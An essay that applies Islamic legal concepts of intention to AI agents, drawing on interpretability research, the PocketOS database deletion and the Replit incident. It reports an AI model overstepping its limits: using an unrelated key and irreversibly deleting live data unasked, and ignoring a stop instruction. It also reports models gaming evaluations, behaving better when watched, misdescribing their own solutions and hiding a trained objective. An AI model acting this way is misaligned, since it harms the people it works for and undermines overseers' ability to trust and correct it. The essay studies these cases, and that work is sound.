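In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern for Texas in the model's internal activity, partway between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had evidently used the state as a step in its reasoning.

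The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had no apparent reason to lie. It had probably learned to explain addition from human-written text and learned to add separately, so its explanation described how people add.

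A third case is closer to what would worry a court. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8 and that 0.8 × 5 = 4. This looked like an ordinary calculation, but the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8.

For the cancelled invoice, internals have an advantage over reruns. Reruns vary because the model picks each word partly at random from several likely ones. But if the examiner feeds the recorded words of the original run back into the same model, the model's internal activity will be almost exactly what it was at the time. The examiner can then remove the pattern for the spending limit at the point where the agent decided to cancel. If this lowers the probability of cancelling from 90% to 4%, the limit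 almost certainly mattered on that occasion, although the agent might still have cancelled without it.

This is difficult in practice. Lindsey and colleagues said that their methods satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours. An invoice agent's log may run to thousands of lines. The examiner also has to be sure that the pattern represents the spending limit and not something that tends to accompany it, such as the end of the month.

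### A search for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could discover an aim that a model would not admit to. Developers often train models with a second program that rates their answers. The researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from such programs by exploiting their supposed flaws, which the researchers had invented. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

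The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. It therefore seems to have acquired a general aim of scoring well with the rating program, not just a collection of habits. Someone who saw only the chocolate would have had trouble telling whether the model had such an aim or just a habit.

Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to find it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging for finding an agent's aims without relying on its word, but the training data helped greatly, so the result doesn't establish that internals alone would have been enough. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an examiner in a real dispute would not. The experiment did not measure how often investigators would report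 a hidden aim in a model that had none.

### Asking a model about its own states

Models can sometimes report what is going on inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted a pattern representing an idea into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, noticed the idea and named it about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. A report was therefore some evidence of an inserted idea, but because the model missed most of them, the lack of a report showed very little.

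Another of Lindsey's experiments tested intention more directly. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity at a point before the word appeared. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it gave a reason for choosing it.

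So the model judged by more than whether the word fitted the sentence. It seems to have consulted its own earlier activity, roughly as we would want an agent to do when reporting its *qasd*. But it was wrong to accept the word as intended, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent plan to say it. It also invented the reason it gave. A court that relied on such a report could hold an agent responsible for an aim that someone else had put there.

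Models do somewhat better at describing their general tendencies. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices, none of which mentioned risk. When asked about their attitude, the models described themselves as risk-takers. This suggests that asking the invoice agent "What do you usually do when spending approaches the limit?" might get a more useful answer than asking "Why did you cancel this invoice?" The answer would also be easy to check by running the agent.

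### Ostentation and test awareness

Jurists and moralists used the term *riya'* (ostentation) for performing an act of worship in order to be seen. In a hadith about the Day of Judgment, a man who died in battle says that he fought for God, and God replies that he fought so that people would call him brave, a motive that nobody watching the battle could have distinguished from the one he claimed.

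Al-Ghazali discusses showing off at length in the *Ihya'*. He quotes a saying, attributed to Muhammad's cousin 'Ali, that a show-off is lazy when he is alone and energetic when he is among people. He also describes a man who stays overnight with others and gets up to pray when they do, although he wouldn't have done so at home. Al-Ghazali doesn't assume that the man is showing off, because being away from home may have removed an obstacle, such as a comfortable bed. To find out, the man should ask himself whether he would still want to pray if he could see the others from behind a screen and they could not see him.

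This is a counterfactual test of intention, about nine centuries older than those computer scientists now use. The worshipper can apply it only to himself, in his imagination, while researchers can tell a model that it is being watched and compare the results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

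The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Besides telling the model that someone was watching, the added line may have suggested that the person setting the task cared about honest behaviour, as a colleague's reminder might. That would be closer to al-Ghazali's comfortable bed than to ostentation. Testing a line that mentioned observation but not behaviour would help separate the two effects.

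peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever appeared to cheat on most of the benchmark's tasks, yet it still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding task that did not look like a trap. In some runs it also gave an inaccurate description of its own solution, stating numbers that differed from the ones in its code. A reader who trusted the description would have thought the solution was honest.

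*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on it by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals go through transcripts of automated tests. A judge then scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of transcripts in which the internal readings tied this awareness to a particular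 choice or action.

| Model | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The objection is fair, because the figure means little without the direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better in order to pass. It may also behave worse, because it thinks that no real supplier will lose any money. If the invoice agent cancelled a real payment in the belief that the whole company was fictional, it would resemble the hunter who took a man for a deer. Anthropic's own guidance asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility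 that test awareness is "more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

The comparison with ostentation has a limit. A man who gives to the poor to be admired loses his reward from God, but the poor still have the money. An agent that pays invoices correctly during a test has likewise done nothing wrong. But the company wanted the test to show how the agent would behave afterwards, which it may not do. The remedy for 'Ali's show-off was a purer intention, but a company can instead monitor the agent's ordinary work, where the agent passes the test by doing its job.

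### Machine outputs as evidence in fiqh

A judge who received such evidence would have to decide what kind of proof it was. In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, Ahmad (2026) calls for a doctrine of computational *bayyina*, meaning rules for when a machine's output counts as clear proof. The paper concerns Sunni law and software that estimates whether a patient with severe brain injury has any remaining awareness. Ahmad does not apply the doctrine to an agent's aims.

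Ahmad lists four grades of certainty in fiqh. Certainty (*yaqin*) admits no doubt, and dominant probability (*zann ghalib*) is enough for most legal purposes. Doubt (*shakk*) blocks or suspends action, and conjecture (*wahm*) has no legal effect. Suppose a monitor reports an 87% probability that a patient's brain has irreversibly stopped working and a 13% probability that some activity remains. Ahmad places such a score above doubt, because others can reproduce it and check it against examinations of patients, but below clear proof. The law requires caution where a life is at stake, so the 13% can't be ignored. Before the software existed, a doctor would have had only a vague unease, but now that the probability is on file, someone has to justify acting against it.

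Ahmad's main precedent is DNA testing in paternity disputes. Fiqh already had its own ways of settling them, including the oaths by which a husband and wife accuse and deny. In 2002 a council of jurists in Mecca accepted that DNA results were certain or nearly so, but held that they should support the established methods, not replace them. Others wanted to go further, relying on Ibn al-Qayyim's view that *bayyina* is anything that reveals the truth. The more cautious jurists treated DNA as circumstantial evidence (*qarina*) and attached conditions, such as authorised laboratories and several independent analyses.

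Independent analysis would matter even more for AI agents. Often only the developer can read a model's internals, and the developer may have to pay if the agent proves defective. Its reading of its own model therefore arguably needs confirmation from someone who gains nothing by it, just as a dying man's statement in favour of one heir needs confirmation from the other heirs.

Zakariyah's account of circumstantial evidence suggests how much weight a court could give a reading once it had admitted it. Most jurists accept such evidence, though a few, including the Hanafi Ibn Nujaym, do not. It can defeat direct testimony, as when four witnesses accuse a woman of adultery and an examination finds that she is a virgin. But it can support a monetary claim or a discretionary penalty much more readily than a fixed punishment. By analogy, readings and notes could help a court decide a claim between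 the company and the developer, or help the company decide whether to withdraw the agent, without being enough to support a finding of deliberate wrongdoing.

In the invoice case, each piece of evidence would support a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that mention the spending limit | The agent took account of the limit before it cancelled | Whether the limit led to the cancellation |
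| Notes that do not mention the limit | That the agent probably had no elaborate plan involving it | Whether the limit mattered anyway |
| An explanation given afterwards | How the model interprets the log | What led to the act |
| A reading of the internals | The limit was active in the model at the time | Whether it made any difference |
| Altering the internals on the recorded run | How much the limit raised the chance of cancelling | Whether the examiner identified the right pattern |
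| Correct payments during a test | What the agent does in conditions like the test | What it does when it sees no sign of a test |

The strongest case would combine notes that mention the limit with an alteration that makes the cancellation unlikely, since these two kinds of evidence can mislead for different reasons. An explanation that the agent gave only after being asked would be the weakest evidence.

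## Whether an intention known only by inference can be judged

Suppose the notes, the reruns and the altered internals all indicate that the agent cancelled the invoice to stay under the spending limit. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that anyone has judged an intention.

### The objection

Nobody observes the agent's intention, so a judge has only signs of it, such as notes, reruns and readings. If two cases have the same signs, the judge must give the same verdict in both, even if the intentions differ. A rule about intention is therefore really a rule about signs, and replacing "intention" with those signs would not change any verdict.

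The sceptic thinks that the word "intention" adds nothing once the signs have settled the verdict. This is a stronger objection than saying that the evidence may mislead, since someone who says that still accepts that there is an intention to be wrong about.

If an intention known only by inference can't be judged, then human courts can't judge a killer's intention either, since nobody observes it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that we ordinarily judge people morally without direct access to their experience. We go by how they behave, how they respond to reasons and whether they can justify themselves.

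A judge who can only infer an intention can still judge it, as long as something could show that he had inferred the wrong one. The sceptic is right that the same signs must lead to the same verdict. A doctor who relies on a thermometer will also treat two patients with the same reading alike. But she is treating their fevers rather than the readings, because she would ignore a reading if she learned that the patient had just drunk hot tea. Knowing what a fever is helps her decide which signs to trust and when to change her mind, and the idea of intention can help a judge in the same way.

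According to Yahia, Powers found that medieval jurists treated their judgments about intent in criminal cases as provisional and fallible, and that an act could almost serve as a "report" of something more real inside the person, though a report can be false. Powers built on Messick's *Indexing the Self*, which discusses how intent relates to outward expression. Yahia is less impressed by the finding because al-Shafi'i had already written about the outward and the inward in the *Umm*.

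### Signs that evidence can overturn

Only some rules of fiqh pass this test. Evidence can overturn the presumption that the finder of a purse means to return it, so the judge is still judging her intention. When a husband pronounces an explicit divorce, no evidence about his intention would change the ruling, so the judge is judging his words instead, and the sceptic is right about this rule.

Both kinds of rule can apply in one case. When an attacker has used a blade, a Hanafi court judges whether he meant to strike the victim, but seems to use a rule about weapons to decide whether he meant to kill.

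Conduct can count against what a person claims about his own niyyah. A commentary on Islam.wiki, which cites the scholar al-Sadlan, describes someone who intends to fast on Monday. If Monday comes and he does not fast, although nothing prevents him, he did not have the intention when the day arrived. He may have had it on Sunday and changed his mind, so his failure to fast does not show that he never had the intention.

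A company could adopt a conclusive rule for its agents, such as withdrawing any agent that cancels an approved invoice. This might be sensible, but the company would be judging what the agent did and should not describe the rule as a judgment of what the agent intended.

### Telling an aim from a reflex

To judge the intention itself, someone has to say what would make an inference about it false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem for tools meant to detect when a model intends to deceive. Researchers can test such a tool only on examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they do not yet have the examples they need.

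One reason is that intentional behaviour and a learned response can look the same. Suppose a dog whines at the door, its owner lets it out, and it plays in the garden. The dog may have wanted its owner to believe that it needed the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned response is the more likely explanation.

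The invoice agent could also have a reflex, perhaps learned in training, to cancel something whenever a total comes close to a limit. Removing the limit would then stop the cancellation, just as it would if the agent were trying to save money. An examiner could instead tell the agent that the payment already counts towards this month's total, so cancelling would save nothing. An agent that aimed to stay under the limit would then have no reason to cancel, while one with a reflex would probably cancel anyway.

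Accusations of deceit need a similar check. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier efforts to teach apes language, says that a deceiver must privately have the facts right. An examiner would therefore need to establish what the agent's own records showed when it misled the supplier.

These tests assume a real difference between having an aim and lacking one. Philosophers disagree about what that difference is, and some deny that it exists in current AI systems.

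### A cause inside the agent

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) treats an intention as a state inside the agent that made a difference to what it did. A committee member's intention to vote yes made a difference to her raising her arm if she would not have raised it without the intention, and with the intention would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances. Likewise, the invoice agent's aim of saving money caused the cancellation if the agent would have paid without that aim, and with it would still have cancelled had the supplier's name been different. The inference that the agent cancelled to save money is wrong if it had no such aim, or had it but would have cancelled without it.

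*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that some AI systems have both. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, beliefs and desires are states that are about something and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects. A language agent, which stores its goals in ordinary sentences and uses them to decide what to do, seems to have such states. An examiner would still have to check that the agent acted on the stored goal.

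The main difficulty is that an intention may not correspond to any single state inside the model. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not represent this idea anywhere, since each such move may come out of its search for good moves. The invoice agent's thrift could also arise without being represented anywhere, so an examiner who found no pattern for it in the model's internals could not conclude that it was absent.

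Many Muslim theologians would also object to the word "cause". *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes the Ash'arite al-Amidi (d. 1233), who held that created power has no real effect on human acts, because God creates them. Ash'arite jurists still judged people's intentions. They could read List's conditions as describing the regular order in which God creates aims and acts, so a judge could apply the test without rejecting Ash'arite theology.

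### A pattern in the agent's behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set a lower standard for attributing beliefs and desires. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. In his view, if this works well enough across many situations, the thing has those beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone can find matching states inside it. An attribution is mistaken if the predictions based on it fail.

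Smith and colleagues take this approach and explain why it is hard to apply to language models. If we know what a creature wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. The agent would cancel the invoice whether it wanted to stay under the limit or to please the manager who set the limit.

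There may be no fact about which of two such similar descriptions is right. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a person says they left their keycard at home, but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A court can usually tolerate this much vagueness. If it only needs to know whether the agent mistook the invoice for a duplicate, both descriptions of the agent's aim give the same answer.

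Patterns of behavior are less helpful for judging the intention behind a single act, because people sometimes act out of character and still mean what they do. Rerunning an AI agent to see how it usually behaves has the same limit.

List suggests a way to combine the two accounts. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, if the intentional stance explains a system well, that is evidence that the system really is an agent. On this view, a judge could start from the pattern of behaviour and set it aside if better evidence about the cause contradicts it. This account seems the most suitable for a court, which usually must judge one past act but often has more evidence about the agent's general behaviour.

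### No intention at all

*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects both accounts as descriptions of language models, arguing that people instinctively assume that anything they can talk to has a mind, and that models learn from human writing to claim mental states they do not have. If this is right, "the agent meant to save money" is a convenient fiction, like "the thermostat wants the room warmer".

Courts can apply a legal fiction consistently, so Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions would work even if no agent intends anything. But the sceptic's objection would then succeed, because nothing a judge could discover about the agent would show whether an attribution of intention was true or false. A rule about conduct that left out intention would be clearer.

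The point about human writing is a good reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. It is a much weaker objection to evidence from rerunning the model or altering its internals, which does not depend on the model's statements. So it does not show that there is no intention to find.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls language models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether the beliefs and desires are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to decide. How soon anyone needs an answer depends on how they will use it. A company deciding whether to keep its invoice agent can work with a quasi-desire to save money, but someone who wants to blame the agent needs to know whether the desire is real.

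### Intentions in acts and in plans

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "intention" to mean different things. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between acting intentionally, the intention with which someone acts, and an intention for the future. The invoice agent could have cancelled intentionally, and with the intention of staying under the limit, without having any intention about next month's invoices.

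Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. An agent that explains a past act by reading its own log does not have this kind of knowledge.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman explained intention in terms of plans. *Acting with AI* (2026), which applies Bratman's theory to liability for AI agents, describes plans as commitments that rule out some options and guide later decisions. They have to fit the agent's beliefs and other intentions and last long enough to organise what it does, although new information can change them. Lu notes that this account does not directly appeal to conscious experience, which makes it easier to apply to software.

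An examiner can also check whether the agent's other actions fit the supposed plan. Suppose the agent writes in its notes on Monday that it will cancel the payment on Friday, but on Wednesday it promises the supplier that the money will arrive on Friday. Unless it was also planning to deceive the supplier, Monday's note was probably not a plan in Bratman's sense. The agent could still have had an aim when it cancelled, so this evidence would count against a long-term scheme but not against a decision made on the day.

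### How the human case differs

Jurists could accept fallible signs of intention partly because they believed that God knows what is in the heart. A litigant who wins property through a mistaken ruling is told not to take it, so God's judgment of the heart still guides a person after the court has erred. It would not guide an AI agent, which has no religious duties. Belief in an all-knowing God also does not settle whether the agent had an aim, since God could be all-knowing even if there were no fact about what the agent aimed at.

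Intention is also harder to infer when an agent copies itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Researchers understand little of what happens inside a model, so they have to infer these mostly from behaviour, but to do that they need to know which copies' behaviour to count. If one copy reads the spending limit and asks a second to find savings, and the second cancels the invoice without seeing the limit, the copy that knew about the limit is not the one that cancelled the invoice.

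Congdon lists the candidates that Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to:

- the model itself
- the hardware that runs it
- a "virtual instance", which may be spread over several machines
- a thread, which is tied to one conversation

Chalmers favours the thread. This is also a practical choice for a court, because a thread's log records a single course of action. But a developer makes repairs by retraining the model, which affects later threads that had nothing to do with the invoice.

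A hunter whose dog hunts alongside a stranger's may also be unable to tell which dog made the kill. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 5487*, Muhammad tells hunters not to eat the game if another hound has joined theirs. The hunter gives up the meat without having to work out what each dog did. Similarly, a company could stop using a group of copies before anyone had worked out which copy had which aim, though this analogy has no juristic authority.

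Training creates a different problem, because it shapes both what a model does and how it explains itself. Upbringing does this to people too, but nobody has adjusted a defendant over thousands of rounds until both the acts and the explanations met a set standard. If an agent's notes agree with its conduct, they may be like two witnesses coached by the same person. Their agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement between independent witnesses.

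The developer may also control the evidence. If nobody else can examine the model, the court would in practice have to treat the developer's description of the agent's aim as conclusive, even though it is open to rebuttal in theory. The sceptic's objection would then apply again. Independent analysis, which some jurists required for DNA tests, would let others correct the description.

Finally, niyyah must accompany the act, but an AI agent may work on one task for days. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department quotes a Shafi'i manual that requires worshippers to join the intention to the words "God is great" at the start of a prayer. Jurists disagree about longer acts of worship. In *Irsyad Fatwa Ramadhan Edition Series 74*, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia discusses whether one intention is enough for the whole month of Ramadan. Malik and the Hanafi jurist Zufar thought it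 was, just as one intention at the start of a prayer covers all its cycles. Most jurists require a new intention every night, because a flaw in one day's fast does not affect the next, whereas an invalid first cycle spoils the whole prayer.

The majority's reasoning suggests how an examiner could divide up an agent's work, although the jurists were writing only about worship. A month of invoices is like Ramadan, because mishandling one payment does not undo the rest. The agent's aim on the first of the month would then be weak evidence of its aim on the twentieth, and the examiner should look for evidence from the time of the cancellation. Moving all of a company's accounts to a new bank is more like a prayer, because one failed step may ruin the whole task. In that case it would be more reasonable to assume that the agent still had its original aim, unless there was evidence that it had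 dropped that aim.

### Qasd without niyyah

An agent might have qasd even if it could never have niyyah. Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that, for Dennett, being an intentional system is necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. Infants and complex animals have aims, but we do not hold them morally responsible.

In his rule about the hound that eats its catch, Muhammad attributes an aim to the hound in this limited sense. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 5487* he says only that he fears the hound hunted for itself, and in *Sahih al-Bukhari 5483* he calls this likely. The rule therefore rests on a fallible inference about an animal that has no duties.

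If AI agents have qasd in the same sense, their aims could likewise matter to the people around them. Once the company knew what its agent tended to pursue, the supplier could argue that the company had been warned, like the owner of a goring bull. A court could also consider the agent's aim in cases such as spoofing. None of this would make the agent a sinner, justify punishing it, or excuse the people who answer for it.

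The agent also could not supply the intention that worship requires. A Muslim may pay *zakat*, the alms tax, through someone else. If he used an AI agent, it might send the money to the right people, but the payment would count as zakat only if he intended it as zakat.

Those who think that even qasd requires a mind can object that these examples concern living creatures. The hound gets hungry, and a child who waits behind a door with a knife may be angry. The examples show that a creature can have an aim without being accountable for it, but not that it can have an aim without a mind. Al-Ghazali's account supports the objection, since he held that a person must know about a thing and want it before acting to get it.

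*Kalām, Humans and AI* adds the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow rules for arranging Chinese characters and produce perfect answers without understanding any of them. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent could handle every sentence about spending limits correctly without knowing what money is. If an examiner found a pattern "for the limit", the meaning would come from the examiner. The tests would establish only that the agent's output depends on its input, as a vending machine's does.

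Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the idea that language models may have beliefs, address how a system that receives only text could understand the world. There is some evidence that models do more than arrange words. List cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of place and time that held up when the wording changed. The invoice agent also has a closer connection to the world than a chatbot, because its actions move money.

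This helps show what a model knows more than what it wants. A model could represent where every city is without wanting to go to any of them, and Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on representations rather than dispositions to act. A jurist could therefore reasonably refuse to use the word qasd for any machine.

The judge would still have to decide why the agent cancelled the payment. It may have done so because of the spending limit, or because it took the invoice for a duplicate. If the judge chose the wrong explanation, he would be mistaken about the agent, whatever word he used, and the company might then repair the wrong fault.

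## One database deletion judged under each view

The invoice agent is imaginary, but in April 2026 a real agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The company's founder and its hosting company both published accounts, so the case is easier to judge than a more famous one from July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live data after he had told it to stop making changes.

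### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The fullest account of the deletion is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test version of the software when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

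The agent needed a key to delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

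The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

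When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test version. It added, "I violated every principle I was given".

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says Railway's keys could not be limited to particular tasks or environments, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but the option wasn't obvious when creating a key. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane himself. Crane's article includes no notes that the agent wrote before it acted, and neither side mentions compensation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Anthropic had not yet replied to a request for comment.

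### A slip, a mistaken belief or a pursued aim

The deletion was a slip if the agent meant to delete another volume and copied the wrong identifier. It rested on a mistaken belief if the agent thought this volume held only test data, as it later wrote. It was a pursued aim if the agent knew that live data would be lost and deleted the volume anyway to continue its task. Even then, the agent need not have wanted to lose the bookings. It would have intended the deletion as a means and the loss of the bookings only obliquely, as a side effect it foresaw.

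In all three versions the agent used a key that nobody had given it for this job. This weakens any comparison with the hunter who mistakes a man for a deer, because the hunter was allowed to shoot deer, while the agent was not allowed to delete even test data. No jurist appears to have ruled on a case like this, so fiqh applies to it only by analogy.

| Decision | Only people answer | Harm is compensated whatever was intended | Aims are defined by choices |
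|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The people who controlled the agent or were at fault | Whoever did the damage directly, even without fault | The same people, but a known aim counts as a warning |
| Is anyone punished? | Not the agent | Not the agent | Not the agent, though its aim may show whether there was an offence |
| Is the agent corrected? | Yes, as one repairs a tool | Yes, by whatever prevents further losses | Yes, in a way that depends on its aim |
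| Is its explanation believed? | It is not a confession | Payment does not depend on it | Only if tests support it |
| Does it get the next task? | If someone stays in charge of it | If its record of harm is good enough | If its aims would be safe in that task |

### Who pays

The rental companies lost the use of their records, and PocketOS lost its database. If the AI agent is treated as an instrument, article 92 of the Majalla would make PocketOS the direct agent, and PocketOS would owe the rental companies for any property it destroyed, whatever the reason for the deletion. People who think only humans are responsible for what AI does could reach the same result because PocketOS chose to run the AI agent.

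PocketOS's own claim is harder to make. If the agent was its instrument, PocketOS destroyed its own database, and article 90 holds it responsible, as the direct actor, ahead of Cursor and Railway. This is close to what Crane's critics said. The claim is stronger if the agent counts as an intervening actor that can't be liable, because Cursor and Railway are then indirect causes and may have to pay for wrongful conduct.

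Railway would resemble a man who digs a well where people walk and leaves it uncovered. Hanafi jurists did not hold the digger liable if the victim knew about the well. Crane says PocketOS did not know how much its key could do, but he also says Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Under the Hanafi rule, his complaint about the key is therefore stronger than his complaint about the backups.

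The agent's aim could matter to Cursor's share of the responsibility. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a serious bug after an agent deleted files and kept running commands that the user had forbidden. If Cursor knew that its agents tended to push past obstacles, it would resemble an owner who knows that his bull gores people. A single slip would be much weaker evidence of such a tendency. The earlier reports also count against PocketOS, which could have read them before giving the agent access to its systems.

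Railway recovered the data, so most of the remaining loss was time, and this changes what anyone can claim. In Hanafi law, someone who takes another man's horse for a month and returns it unharmed generally owes nothing for the month's use, with exceptions such as property kept for hire. Shafi'i jurists charge him rent. By analogy, the rental companies would have a better claim for their lost Saturday under Shafi'i law. Someone who holds that harm should always be compensated would still have to decide whether lost time counts as harm.

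Crane said he had contacted lawyers. In the Replit case, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised the customer a refund, according to NDTV. A refund may settle a complaint, but it returns the price of the service, which may not match the loss.

### Whether anyone is punished

None of the three views would punish the agent. The jurists who wrote about AI for the Doha meeting denied that AI, including coding agents, is a responsible subject. People who care mainly about compensation would see no point in a punishment that compensates nobody. Those who define aims by choices could conclude that the agent had a bad aim, but they would still need a reason to think it deserved blame.

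The case for punishing the people involved is also weak. Al-Qarafi's conditions for the most severe penalties include knowledge, and nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Railway seems to have known that the deletion would happen. If any of them were careless, that would be a reason to make them pay compensation.

The agent's aim would matter more if legislators gave agents legal duties. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they do something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and they intend to impair it or are reckless about whether they will. A human contractor who copied the wrong identifier would have a good defence. One who guessed without checking might be reckless, and one who knowingly wiped live data would have little defence. A court could classify the agent's conduct in the same way, but the consequences would have to fall on the people behind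 it.

### Whether the agent is retrained, restricted or withdrawn

Railway acted within days, before anyone had established why the agent deleted the database. Deletions requested by software now take effect only after 48 hours, and users can undo them until then, as they already could when deleting volumes through Railway's website. The change resembles the Maliki practice of blocking the means because it stops a harmful pattern regardless of the purpose of the person or program using it.

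Other safeguards depend more on why the agent acted. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. A weaker version that only requires the agent to repeat the volume's name would give much less protection.

| Safeguard | Slip | Mistaken belief | Pursued aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the volume's name | Probably helps | Does not help if the name looks harmless | Does not help |
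| A warning says that the volume holds live data | Probably helps | Probably helps | Does not help |
| A person approves each deletion | Helps if the person checks | Helps if the person checks | Helps if the person checks |
| The key works only for web addresses | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the agent finds another key |
| Users can undo a deletion for 48 hours | Helps if someone notices | Helps if someone notices | Helps if someone notices |

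A company that can't find out what the agent was doing should therefore start with the last three, which are also compatible with all the views. Someone who regards the agent as a tool can support them as repairs to a dangerous workplace, and someone who thinks it has aims can support them as limits on what it can do to pursue them.

Retraining is different, because the developer has to diagnose the fault accurately to know what to change. If the agent slipped, the developer could train it to copy identifiers more accurately, and if it guessed, to check first. If it knowingly destroyed data to finish a job, it needs to learn to stop and ask. By analogy with al-Kasani's correction of a child (*ta'dib*), none of this requires a finding of guilt. PocketOS could not have retrained Claude and could only restrict the agent or stop using it.

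Abdelwahab says that a next-word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does". But he also attributes an aim to the agent when he says it decided the deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. He may mean this loosely, but an engineer would probably struggle to explain why the agent deleted a volume, rather than doing anything else a word predictor might do, without mentioning the credential problem it was trying to solve.

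### Whether anyone believes its explanation

The agent's statement combines an admission that it deleted the volume without being asked with an excuse that it thought only the test version would be affected. Jurists disagreed about human statements of this kind. If a man says, "I owed him a thousand, but I have paid," Hanafi jurists hold him to the debt and make him prove the payment. Under the usual Hanbali view, his whole statement is accepted if he swears an oath, unless there is other evidence of the debt. An agent's oath is worthless, so the Hanafi approach is the better model here.

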